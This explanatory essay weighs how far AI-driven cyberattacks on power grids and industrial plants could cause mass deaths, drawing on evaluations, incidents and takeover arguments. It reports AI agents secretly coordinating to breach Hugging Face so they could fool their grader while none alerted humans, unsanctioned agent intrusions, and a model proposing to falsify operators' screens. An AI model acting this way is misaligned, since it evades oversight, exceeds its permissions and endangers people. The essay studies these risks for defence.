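The need for many successes severely limits an unskilled attacker but barely limits a highly skilled one, and the change between the two is abrupt. An AI that improved from six successes in ten attempts to eight in ten would be more than 200 times as likely to reach 40 successes. Developers who measured only the success rate for single actions might see steady progress and miss how much more dangerous the AI had become.

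The attacker can also make more attempts. If each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success, an AI that tried 100 substations instead of 50 would have a 98 percent chance of disabling at least 40. A human team would need many more people to double its attempts, whereas a swarm of AI agents might mostly need more computers. However, extra attempts require extra targets. A country has thousands of substations but far fewer chemical plants where an attack could kill 1,000 people.

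Correlation changes the results even more. Suppose all 50 sites use similar equipment, and an AI has a method that it cannot test beforehand. Each attempt has a 90 percent chance of working if the method is sound, but only a 10 percent chance if it is flawed. If the method is equally likely to be sound or flawed, the average success rate is still 50 percent. But the chance of at least 40 successes rises from 0.001 percent for independent attempts to about 50 percent, because the attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Shared equipment therefore helps weak attackers most. It can slightly hurt strong ones, since a single flaw in the method could ruin the whole attack. Many copies of one AI would probably add to the correlation, because they would have the same skills and blind spots.

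But each additional attempt also gives defenders another chance to learn of the attack. If each intrusion has a 5 percent chance of triggering a warning in time to protect all the other sites, an AI can complete 40 intrusions without triggering such a warning only 13 percent of the time. For 100 intrusions, this falls to 0.6 percent, so making more attempts looks less worthwhile. If the chance of a warning is 1 percent per intrusion, however, the AI could complete 40 intrusions about two thirds of the time.

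CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, by Andrew Faulhaber, recommends sharing warnings so that an attacker cannot get into many networks and cause harm in all of them at once. Faulhaber writes that warnings travel slowly because companies often have little reason to report an intrusion, some may not share the data, and smaller ones cannot always afford the services that pass warnings on. Some intruders have stayed hidden for years. In February 2024, American agencies reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years.

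A disaster lasts only if defenders also keep failing to end it. If they have a 50 percent chance of ending an outage each day, it will last more than a week less than 1 percent of the time. If their daily chance is 10 percent, it will last that long almost half the time.

### One faulty file on 19 July 2024

An accident at CrowdStrike, an American company, is the clearest recent example of one fault spreading across many sectors. CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for signs of attack and regularly receives new instructions over the internet. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a file with one more input than the software had rules for, and computers running Windows crashed. Adam Meyers told Congress on the company's behalf that checks it had used for a decade had missed the mismatch (*Testimony of Adam Meyers*, 2024).

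The crash affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). But those computers ran many important services. CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the 500 largest American companies.

*IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) reports that five American airlines grounded flights and some banks had trouble processing transactions. Most airlines recovered after the weekend. Delta took longer, cancelling 7,000 flights over five days, according to Axios' *Delta to seek "at least $500 million" from CrowdStrike and Microsoft* (2024).

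Some emergency services coped better than others. In Phoenix and Portland, staff could still answer 911 calls but had to handle them without their computer systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024). Parts of Alaska and Ohio had problems with 911 calls, and authorities published other numbers to call. New Hampshire switched to backup systems and had its 911 servers running again by about 4 am, according to the New Hampshire Division of Emergency Services and Communications (2024).

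*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) detected disruption at 759 American hospitals and found 1,098 services that had stopped. About 22 percent directly concerned patients, including access to scans and some systems that monitor unborn babies. More than half were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8 percent were down for more than two days.

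Tully and colleagues measured services rather than deaths, and any deaths the outage caused could be hard to detect. About 8,400 people die in the United States on an ordinary day, and chance alone moves that count by about 1 percent, or 84 deaths. The outage probably did not kill thousands of Americans in a day, but it could have killed dozens without anybody noticing.

Telephone networks kept working. So did the power grid, according to six regional operators who spoke to the trade newsletter Public Power Current or posted on social media that day. A blogger on Energy Central, a power-industry website, argued that rules requiring utilities to test updates before installing them had saved the grid. This is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation, because New England's grid operator said the fault had affected some of its internal systems. The blogger also argued that a failed control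 centre would probably not have cut anyone's power, because utilities have fully redundant backups and practise switching to them.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file within about an hour and a half, but computers that had already crashed could not receive the correction normally. *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) reports that most customers only had to restart their machines, while Tully and colleagues describe slow manual work at each computer. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99 percent of its Windows installations were working again by 29 July.

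A single file therefore disrupted airports, banks, hospitals and police forces within hours, which would have seemed nearly impossible if you had multiplied those sectors' separate failure rates. It did not cause a mass-casualty disaster, because the machines closest to physical danger mostly ran other software or did not install the update. A deliberate attack could be worse, because the attacker would not withdraw the file and might erase data instead of causing a crash that engineers could reverse. However, Meyers told Congress that CrowdStrike now releases such files to one group of customers at a time and can stop when it sees a problem. That should catch most accidents, but it might miss malicious code that stays inactive at first.

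### What stops when the power stops?

An attacker doesn't need to break every service separately, because most of them depend on electricity. The London study of attacks like the first Ukrainian one began as a working paper that traced these connections, *Stochastic Counterfactual Analysis for the Vulnerability Assessment of Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Oughton, Ralph and colleagues, 2017). It simulated the loss of 15, 30 or 60 substations, chosen at random from 252 large ones in London and the surrounding regions. Between one and five million people lost power in the nine cases it examined closely.

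The number of substations attacked mattered much more than their size. The worst 1 percent of attacks on 15 substations cut off power to at least about 1.5 million people, while a typical attack on 30 cut off more than two million. This supports the view that an attacker must succeed many times to cause large-scale harm. It also means guarding a few big sites is not enough, and Oughton and colleagues recommended protecting all substations more or less equally.

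Phone masts, waterworks and sewage works failed in roughly the same places as the power. Disruption to railways and airports depended more on whether the attack included a few critical substations, and some attacks disrupted train journeys as far as Scotland. The model probably overstates these effects because it leaves out backup batteries and generators, so every site fails as soon as its substation does.

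Real services have reserves, but these run out at different times. The periods below are rough and vary widely from place to place.

| Service | What it needs | Typical reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | Power for the masts | Batteries for a few hours |
| Water | Power for pumps, deliveries of chemicals | Towers and tanks for a day or two |
| Hospitals | Power, water, supplies, staff who can travel | Generator fuel for a few days |
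| Petrol stations | Power for pumps, data links for card payments | Full tanks, but often no way to pump |
| Power stations | Fuel, communications, cooling water | Little for gas, weeks for coal, months for nuclear |

A blackout that ends within hours uses up few of these reserves, while one that lasts a week uses up most of them. A blackout can also cause other failures that make it worse. During the Texas storm of February 2021, power cuts stopped equipment at gas wells and pipelines, which left gas-fired power stations with less fuel. A longer blackout might make phones useless, and repair crews need phones and fuel to restore power.

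Faulhaber's article opens with a scenario set in 2030 in which electricity, banking, petrol, flights, traffic lights and phones have all failed, and hospitals are running out of backup power. Nearly all of these failures could follow from the loss of electricity, so an AI that caused one long blackout might cause most of the others without attacking each system separately.

Many people in Texas and Puerto Rico lost running water as well as power, so the death rates from those disasters already include much of the harm from losing services that depend on electricity. The estimate for a blackout therefore doesn't need a separate toll for each service. Those death rates don't include the added harm from an attack on reserves such as hospital generators or emergency phone systems. If such an attack doubled the death rate, a week without power for 100 million people would kill between 10,000 and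 40,000, still far short of a million.

### Manual operation, repair crews and neighbours

People who can do a job by hand are a valuable safeguard because a software fault does not disable them. Crews in Ukraine closed breakers themselves, two employees kept the water plant in Braham running, and dispatchers in Phoenix wrote down callers' details. The work was slower or more tiring in each case, but the service continued.

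Places that still work can also help those that don't. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, tens of thousands of utility workers travelled to the north-eastern United States to repair lines, and France and Morocco helped Spain restart its grid in 2025. This safeguard can fail along with the others, because it depends on the neighbours being unharmed. Even neighbours that still work can quickly become overloaded. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* reports that when an attack disabled four hospitals, ambulance arrivals at two neighbouring emergency departments rose by 35 percent, and the number of patients who left without being seen more than doubled. If the attack had disabled all six hospitals, those patients would have had to travel much further.

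The public usually adapts too. Drivers in California crashed slightly less often during planned power cuts, and people told to save water generally do. But the public can make a shortage worse. In May 2021 ransomware infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast, and the company shut the pipeline for several days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and petrol stations ran dry in places that might otherwise have had enough.

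How long utilities can run manually is uncertain. Automated utilities may have too few people to staff every substation, and workers forget procedures they never practise. Running a large city's water works by hand for a month would also be a much harder test than Braham's.

### Why have cyberattacks killed so few people?

Criminals and governments have been breaking into important systems for decades, yet the known deaths are few. Ransomware killed an estimated 69 to 76 Medicare patients in American hospitals over six years. Straw and colleagues mention a settled lawsuit that linked an infant's death to an attack. They collected 316 types of harm to patients, but 184 came from Reddit posts, which are difficult to verify. There is no publicly confirmed death from a cyberattack on a power grid, a public water supply or an airliner.

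Russia's war in Ukraine is evidence against attributing the low toll to restraint. Russia was already killing civilians with missiles, so it had little obvious reason to hold back online. But its cyberattacks at the start of the 2022 invasion were limited and Ukraine recovered quickly, according to *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Later ones mostly collected intelligence for missile and drone strikes. The paper also cites a proposed "subversive trilemma", in which making an attack faster, more destructive or easier to control usually makes it worse in the other two respects. This trade-off would be especially severe for an AI trying to do as much damage as possible quickly.

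Still, Russia may have chosen missiles only because they worked better. A country with a large arsenal has little reason to put its best people on a difficult cyberattack, but an AI without weapons would have no alternative.

Outside wars, most recorded attackers did not want to kill. Criminals want to be paid, and states fear retaliation. Terrorists might want many deaths, but they have generally lacked the skill to cause them. Hardly any recorded attacks therefore came from someone with both the ability and the wish to cause mass death. Perhaps the closest are the 2017 intrusion into the Saudi plant's safety system and the 2020 attempt to poison water in Israel, though the aim of the first is uncertain. Both failed, but two failures in a row would happen one time in four even if such attempts succeeded half the time.

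Luck has also kept the toll down. On the day WannaCry struck, it stopped spreading after a researcher found a way to switch it off. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) calls this fortuitous. Even so, infected hospitals cancelled 13,500 outpatient appointments and admitted 6 percent fewer patients that week.

Bahrami and colleagues argue that the earlier limits were human and that AI could remove them. Human teams can study only so many targets, run only so many operations and replace their tools only so fast. If an AI attacked faster than defenders could recover, effects that are temporary today would become permanent in practice. This is a serious argument, but two of the five people who wrote the paper work for a company that builds AI for offensive hacking, and they may be inclined to think highly of such AI.

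*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. It concludes that AI would strengthen some and weaken others, with no single answer overall. The arguments include both that attackers need only one success and that they must get through every defence. Which one applies depends on the attacker's aim. A criminal gang can make money from attacking one hospital. An AI that wanted to kill a few thousand people might need to attack only one chemical plant, but to kill millions it would have to succeed repeatedly.

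*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists among possible superweapons an AI cyberweapon that could "suddenly and comprehensively destroy a state's critical infrastructure". Such a weapon would need either a very high success rate at thousands of sites with different equipment or a weakness that most of them shared. The calculations above do not rule out either, but CrowdStrike's update reached 8.5 million computers without shutting down the grid.

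Speed would also help an attacker less than comparing the rates of attack and recovery suggests, because an AI that acts only through software cannot reach a substation that a crew has disconnected from the network and operates by hand. Suppose an AI disables 30 substations and crews can restore 10 a day. To keep the blackout going indefinitely, the AI would have to disable another 10 every day. If crews run the restored substations by hand, the AI would have to deceive them or find new targets, and it would have fewer of those each day.

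## What have AI systems done against industrial controls so far?

There is no publicly confirmed case of an AI damaging machinery or cutting off a service on its own. In one test, AI models completed a simulated attack on industrial controls, but nobody was defending the network. AI models also moved a robotic arm in a separate test, with people approving every physical action. In at least one real case, an attacker used AI to work faster through a water utility's office computers but did not reach its machinery. Most of this evidence comes from a single year in which the models improved quickly, so it may soon be out of date.

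### Three successes in ten attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built two simulated networks for the models to attack. The first imitates a company's office network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In the second, called Cooling Tower, the models attempt a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

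In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, was the first to complete the office attack. It failed at Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers there, so the failure says little about its skill with industrial controls. A newer version of the model did better a few weeks later, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes:

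| Model | Office network | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 attempts | no success reported |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and the rise from three to six on the office network could be luck.

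A modest improvement at each step may also be enough to turn a 30 percent success rate into a high one. If all seven steps in Cooling Tower were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model with an 84 percent chance of completing each step would finish 30 percent of its attempts, and one with a 95 percent chance would finish 70 percent. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend.

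But these networks were much easier to attack than real ones. They were small, and AISI had already given the models access to them. They had no defenders or defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Even without defenders, an AI with an independent 30 percent chance of success at each site would have practically no chance of disabling 40 substations out of 50.

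### A robotic arm in a laboratory

In October 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy, let AI models act on physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one, a model got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found a robotic arm and moved it.

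Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* lists the limits of the test. Booz Allen chose the objectives and the environment and did not name the models, and nobody has repeated the experiment independently. Booz Allen also had people approve every action that could have a physical effect, and a person who checks each command may catch mistakes that would have exposed an unsupervised AI. One model raised the possibility of making operators' screens show false information, which would be the most dangerous ability for dams and aircraft, but it did not deceive a real operator.

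Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* also ranks models by how well they attack ordinary computer networks. In its tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took full control of the network in every attempt. The models did much worse at finding new weaknesses. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, nearly all of them found a flaw that testers had planted, but all nine that looked for a real, unseen flaw in a large piece of software failed. This is only modestly reassuring for utilities, because their older equipment often has weaknesses that are already public.

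### Ninety percent of what?

The security company Frenos tested ten models on attacks against water and power systems, and the three best produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 percent of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Most of the study's 16,980 tests were single decisions. Only 2,520 required a complete plan, and 576 were simulated runs.

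A workable plan is far from a successful attack. Frenos gave the models information about the systems, and no real utility was involved. The company says that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, and that the study does not show they could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction. Frenos also sells security to the same industry, so it benefits if the threat looks large. It has not named the models, which makes the result hard to check.

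The gap between models may be more informative than the headline figure. The best foreign open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) produced workable plans in 36.2 percent of attempts, and the best American one did so in 5.2 percent. A company can block a hacker from using its commercial model but not from using a downloaded copy. For now, the models that are hardest to control also seem to be much worse at this task. That may not last, since the highest Chinese score for carrying out attacks in Booz Allen's ranking rose from 47 to 70 in one update. The highest American score was 86.

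### The water utility in Monterrey

In the best-documented real case, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026 and stole large amounts of data. The security company Gambit recovered many of the attacker's files and asked Dragos to study those from a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* says the attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to process the collected data.

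The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment, but while exploring the office network, Claude found a system connected to the utility's operations and correctly identified it as important. Attempts to log in to it failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the operational systems. Decent passwords seem to have been enough to stop the attack, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026).

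Dragos concluded that AI had reduced days or weeks of work to hours, but that the techniques were already public and the models added no new ability to manipulate industrial equipment. It also said it had not seen AI autonomously disrupt infrastructure in any real attack. This judgement is more credible because Dragos sells protection for industrial systems and would profit from a more alarming one.

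Dragos's chief executive was still using Monterrey as his example at a press briefing on 20 November 2026, which suggests that no clearer public case had appeared by then. He also said that until about 2021 infrastructure differed so much between countries and industries that attackers had to prepare each act of physical sabotage separately, according to HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘*. If equipment is now becoming more alike, attackers can reuse more of their work.

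### Which attacks caused physical damage?

Attacks that damage machinery remain rare, with or without AI. The security company Kaspersky counted about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, and Help Net Security notes that only a handful reached the machinery. In the most damaging attack, an intruder destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food plant, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the refrigeration system. A program written to sabotage Israeli water plants never worked because of a coding error. Yeni Şafak reports that hackers in France interfered with supermarket refrigeration, spoiling food and starting fires.

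| Case | Physical effect | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli food plant | compressors destroyed | none reported |
| French supermarkets | spoiled food and fires | none reported |
| British power station | four-day shutdown | suspected, on indirect evidence |
| Minnesota water systems | short interruptions | not established |
| Monterrey water utility | none known | most of the technical work |
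| Controllers at American sites | none confirmed | wrote the attackers' scripts |

The evidence that AI was used against the British power station is thin. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reports in its newsletter that Iranian hackers are suspected of using AI against both Britain and the United States. But US agencies had found AI-written code only in the activity against American equipment, and experts went no further than calling it reasonably likely that the same group was behind the activity in both countries.

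No row in this table shows both damage and clear use of AI. That could be partly because investigators can miss the use of AI. They know about Claude's role in Monterrey because they recovered the attacker's files, but a hacker who asks a chatbot how compressors fail may leave no trace of it at the plant.

Sending a command to industrial equipment is often easy, but the intruder in Israel also had to know which command would ruin a compressor. Help Net Security argues that most attacks on plants have been little more than a nuisance mainly because few attackers have this knowledge. An AI that supplied it would remove a real obstacle. In Monterrey, Claude supplied part of this knowledge by recognising what the system was for, but it never had to work out how to break anything.

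### The warning of August 2026

On 19 August 2026, five American agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. Attackers were using scripts written by AI against programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery, in sectors including energy, water and chemicals. The agencies think AI has greatly reduced the skill and time needed to develop such scripts.

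The U.S. agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring the equipment and preparing to disrupt it later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The agencies' advisory lists safety incidents and damaged equipment among the possible consequences but does not report that either has happened.

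People who protect industrial sites also report more activity. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed them in 2026. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 44 percent named internet-reachable devices as a way in for attackers, up from 33 percent in 2025. Only 18 percent were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an attack that used AI. These are respondents' impressions, and it is often hard to tell whether AI wrote a piece of malicious code. According to the survey report, the entry points were largely the same as the year before, but attacks had become faster, more numerous and harder to notice.

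An increase in attacks could be dangerous even if the attacks are no more sophisticated than before. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes this argument about wastewater systems, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Each plant serves so few people that attacking one was hardly worth a skilled hacker's time, but attacking hundreds at once becomes worthwhile if AI does most of the hacking.

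### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. OpenAI was testing the agents and believed it had isolated them from each other, but they had found a way to exchange messages. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary of two investigations, one by OpenAI and one by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, the agents broke in to look for information that might help them fool the automatic system that graded them.

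About 700 of the group's roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, which they divided into eight lines of work. One agent had earlier assigned tasks to others so they would not duplicate each other's research. Some agents recognised that their evaluators had not intended the attack and refused to take part, others joined after their peers urged them to, and none warned a human.

The agents organised hundreds of workers without a human manager, which is relevant to van der Merwe's argument that coordination is the main obstacle to a $100 billion attack on the grid. A conspiracy of 1,200 people would also have had a good chance of including an informer. But similar models tend to behave alike, so the silence of 1,200 agents is not 1,200 separate pieces of evidence. A different model, or the same one trained differently, might have produced many informers.

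The attack involved computer systems but no machinery. The agents had one main target and could see the result of each attempt and try again, which an attacker on many substations often could not do. Even on computers, some agents got in the way of others. The episode is therefore good evidence that AI agents can divide up a large project, but much weaker evidence that they could disable 50 substations on the same afternoon.

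Other agents have exceeded their instructions. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during its own tests. Some were against real people and organisations, but AISI knew of no resulting harm. Anthropic found that its agents had broken into companies from test environments it had thought were secure. The newsletter also mentions that an agent under test at AISI tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a student in Texas, who believed the agent was human, caught the attempt.

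### Were the sceptics of 2025 right?

In autumn 2025 several experts told Transformer that they were not very worried about catastrophic cyberattacks by AI. The security technologist Bruce Schneier said early results from simply telling an AI to break into a network were "not zero, but they're not great". Halstead, who had noted that most cyberattacks do little damage, called an attack on the most important infrastructure "a very high capability bar" because it requires many different tasks in unfamiliar surroundings.

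Schneier's description no longer fits the best models, at least on undefended networks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded every time in Booz Allen's test, and Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in more than half of its attempts. Schneier also predicted that AI would get better at this.

Halstead's two points have held up better. The known physical damage from cyberattacks in 2026 was still small, and no AI has publicly shown that it can take over well-defended infrastructure. But his argument from past damage has weakened because AI is quickly changing what attackers can do. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, similarly objected in the same article that nobody has a record of past accidents for systems this new.

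Schneier also expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can permanently fix a weakness once they find it. That seems plausible for software that updates overnight, but industrial equipment takes much longer to fix.

### Finding flaws faster than plants can fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, in which a group of large technology companies uses Mythos Preview to find and repair weaknesses before attackers do. The trade magazine POWER reports that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in an operating system known for its security. These finds do not necessarily contradict Booz Allen's nine failures, because a search that finds thousands of flaws can still miss any particular one.

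AI can help defenders too. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux operating system, was sceptical at first but has acknowledged that some software fixes written by AI were good. Amazon's cloud business says an AI system has cut the time its engineers spend analysing security logs from an average of six hours to seven minutes. Booz Allen, which sells cyber defences, claims that its methods reduced the success of AI attackers by more than 95 percent in tests, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*.

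Writing a repair is only the first step for a power station. The operator may have to plan an outage, coordinate with the manufacturer and get a regulator's approval before installing it. POWER puts the delay at months or years. The effect of that delay is simple to calculate:

known flaws still open = flaws found per year × years needed to fix each one

Suppose researchers find four flaws a year in some type of controller and plants take 18 months to install each repair. At any time, about six known flaws are unrepaired. If AI raises the number found to 40 a year and the delay stays the same, about 60 are unrepaired. To get back to six, plants would have to install each repair within about eight weeks. These numbers are invented, but they show that finding flaws faster can leave plants more exposed for years, even when defenders are the ones finding them. Plants could instead become less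 exposed if defenders keep the details secret until plants have installed the repairs, although attackers with similar AI might find the same flaws themselves.

Operators can get some protection without waiting for repairs. In August the agencies advised them to keep controllers off the internet wherever possible and to control access strictly, which protects against unknown flaws as well as known ones. A large utility can often do this within weeks, but a small town may depend on a contractor's remote connection and may not know which of its devices are exposed. The US government has started a six-month pilot, Project Watershed 250, to find and address such weaknesses at facilities in Texas, and officials intend to extend it nationwide if it works.

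## Does the limit still hold if people hand AI the controls, or if it has a longer plan?

If people put an AI in charge of power grids, it could cause a very large blackout far more easily than an intruder could. But the death toll would not rise nearly as much, as long as crews could still run the equipment without the AI. A misaligned AI with a longer plan is more worrying because it might keep the grid running for years and use the electricity and money to prepare something worse.

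### Would people hand over the keys?

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* argues that a dangerous AI would not need to seize infrastructure, because people would already have given it control. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants developers to stop building ever more powerful AI, though the essay gives only its author's opinion. The argument has four steps:

- Organisations adopt AI because it works. In 2016, for example, Google used it to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 percent.
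- Competition removes the checks. If one investment firm studies every trade its AI recommends and a rival trades without checking, the rival can make many more trades and much more money once the AI outperforms people.
- Going back becomes unacceptable. A hospital that saves 200 patients a week with AI, instead of 100 without it, cannot remove the AI without letting 100 people die.
- People cannot agree to switch it off in time. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the nation's power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and danger, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

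Grid operators have begun to adopt AI, but cautiously. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70 percent of operators used AI to manage and plan equipment, but only 23 percent used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators doubted that they should rely on AI for critical decisions and preferred to use it for advice.

AI advice can quickly become a routine part of running a grid, as it has in California. In 2025, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* described a trial at the state's grid operator, in which a language model would help staff check requests to take lines and generators out of service, and operators would still make the final decision. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that the tool is now in daily use and that reviewers still make the final decision.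 Khuhro is an executive at the company that supplies the tool, so he has an interest in presenting it well.

According to Khuhro, the operator receives more than 700 new requests a day, and reviewing them takes analysts about 40 hours in total, or a little over three minutes each. The AI analyses more than 500 in under eight minutes, or less than a second each. Reviewers can't check its work that fast, so the tool saves the most time if they look less closely at requests it has passed. The reviewers could lose authority in practice without anyone deciding to reduce it.

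An AI that only advises can still do damage. In the 2003 American blackout, operators did not see the danger because their alarm software had stopped working. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes an AI tool that a US national laboratory is developing for control-room alarms. If operators came to depend on such a tool, it could mislead them even if it did not control any switches.

Some operators plan to go further. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, lists better real-time control among the expected benefits of AI-driven automation.

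Competition matters less here than in the investment example. A grid operator is usually a regional monopoly, so it does not lose customers to a faster rival, and a blackout would hurt its managers far more than a slow review. But other parts of the electricity business do compete, including *virtual power plants*, which use software to direct thousands or millions of home batteries, electric cars and thermostats as if they were one power station. CSIS reports a government projection that these could meet 10 to 20 percent of peak American demand by 2030. The disturbance that set off the Iberian blackout equalled about 8 percent of Spanish demand, so one AI directing all those devices might cause something similar. Many companies would divide control of these devices, which makes this less likely unless they use the same AI.

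Air traffic control is closer to the California case. A European control centre in Maastricht uses machine learning to predict aircraft routes, and British researchers have let AI agents direct simulated aircraft in a digital copy of English airspace. No AI is publicly known to have given instructions to airliners on its own. The autopilot on some Airbus models follows collision warnings without waiting for the pilot, but it is conventional software with one narrow task. Many of the forecasting tools in control rooms are also narrow, and a program that predicts tomorrow's wind cannot pursue aims of its own. General-purpose models that plan and act over many steps are the greater concern.

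The most complete handover so far is on the roads, where AI drives taxis and people help only when it gets stuck. Companies compete hard for that business, which fits MIRI's argument, but California's ban on Waymo taxis using freeways suggests that a regulator can still reverse a handover.

### How hard would it be to switch the AI off?

Edison's case is an imperfect comparison because switching off a grid's AI would not switch off the grid. California's grid operator could return to manual review tomorrow if it could staff 40 hours of skilled labour a day. But after ten years with the AI, many of the people who knew how to do the work might have left. Going back would be much easier if operators kept staff who practise without the AI.

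Societies sometimes give up infrastructure they depend on. Nuclear plants supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. By May 2012 Japan had shut down every reactor, despite the cost of imported fuel and the risk of shortages. But the shutdown followed a visible disaster, took 14 months, and was possible because other power stations could produce more. People would have less time to react to an AI attack, and might have no equally good replacement for the systems they shut down.

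Players in RAND's tabletop exercises give MIRI some support. Smith and colleagues report that players in all four runs wanted to shut down machines that the AI might have taken over, but thought the US government had little ability to do so. Many of the machines belonged to private companies, and some came from abroad. Players suggested building physical shutdown switches into such equipment, although worries about security and civil rights came up in some discussions.

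### What an authorised AI would still run into

An AI that people have made an operator can bypass most of the barriers that stop an outsider, but it still faces equipment that does not accept its commands.

| Safeguard | Would an authorised AI still face it? |
|---|---|
| Passwords, network barriers and intrusion alarms | Mostly not, within its own system |
| Unfamiliar equipment | No, at the sites it runs |
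| Supervisors who check commands | Yes, if they have time and independent information |
| Protective relays, railway interlockings and collision warnings | Yes, unless it can also change their settings |
| Relief valves and walls around tanks | Yes |
| Crews who can operate equipment by hand | Yes, if enough of them remain |
| Help from neighbouring grids | Yes, unless the same AI runs those too |

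The need for many separate successes then matters much less. If the AI's success rate at each substation rises from 50 to 90 percent and the attempts are independent, disabling at least 40 out of 50 goes from practically impossible to almost certain.

The number of deaths would still depend on how long the power stayed off. At the death rate of the 2021 Texas blackout, a million deaths would require all 340 million Americans to lose power for about 134 days. The rate would surely change over four months, perhaps greatly, but crews would have many weeks to disconnect the AI and restart parts of the grid themselves.

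A handover could therefore raise the limit on harm most by weakening recovery. An AI that also planned maintenance, training and spare parts might let the skills and equipment needed to run the grid without it decline for years. This could happen without the AI intending it, since managers have financial reasons to cut staff who seem to have little to do. If the same AI also ran neighbouring grids, a fault or hostile act could remove the kind of help that Spain received from France and Morocco.

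### Why attack the power supply that it runs on?

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself. AI depends on people to run the power stations that supply its electricity, replace broken parts and make the specialised chips it runs on. Those chips last about five to seven years. The supply chain for new ones spans many countries, and some of what experienced engineers know about making them has never been written down.

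In a blackout the AI would have much less time, because data centres usually have generator fuel for a few days at most. An AI that cut grid power to its own computers might stop working before most of its victims were in danger. AI Impacts makes its argument about killing all of humanity, but the argument also applies to a long worldwide blackout.

The limit is much weaker for a regional blackout, because an AI whose computers were in one country could attack another country's grid. It also applies only if the AI cares about the future. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without long-term goals might destroy itself along with its victims, as human murderers sometimes do, but points out that such an AI would also have less reason to seek power.

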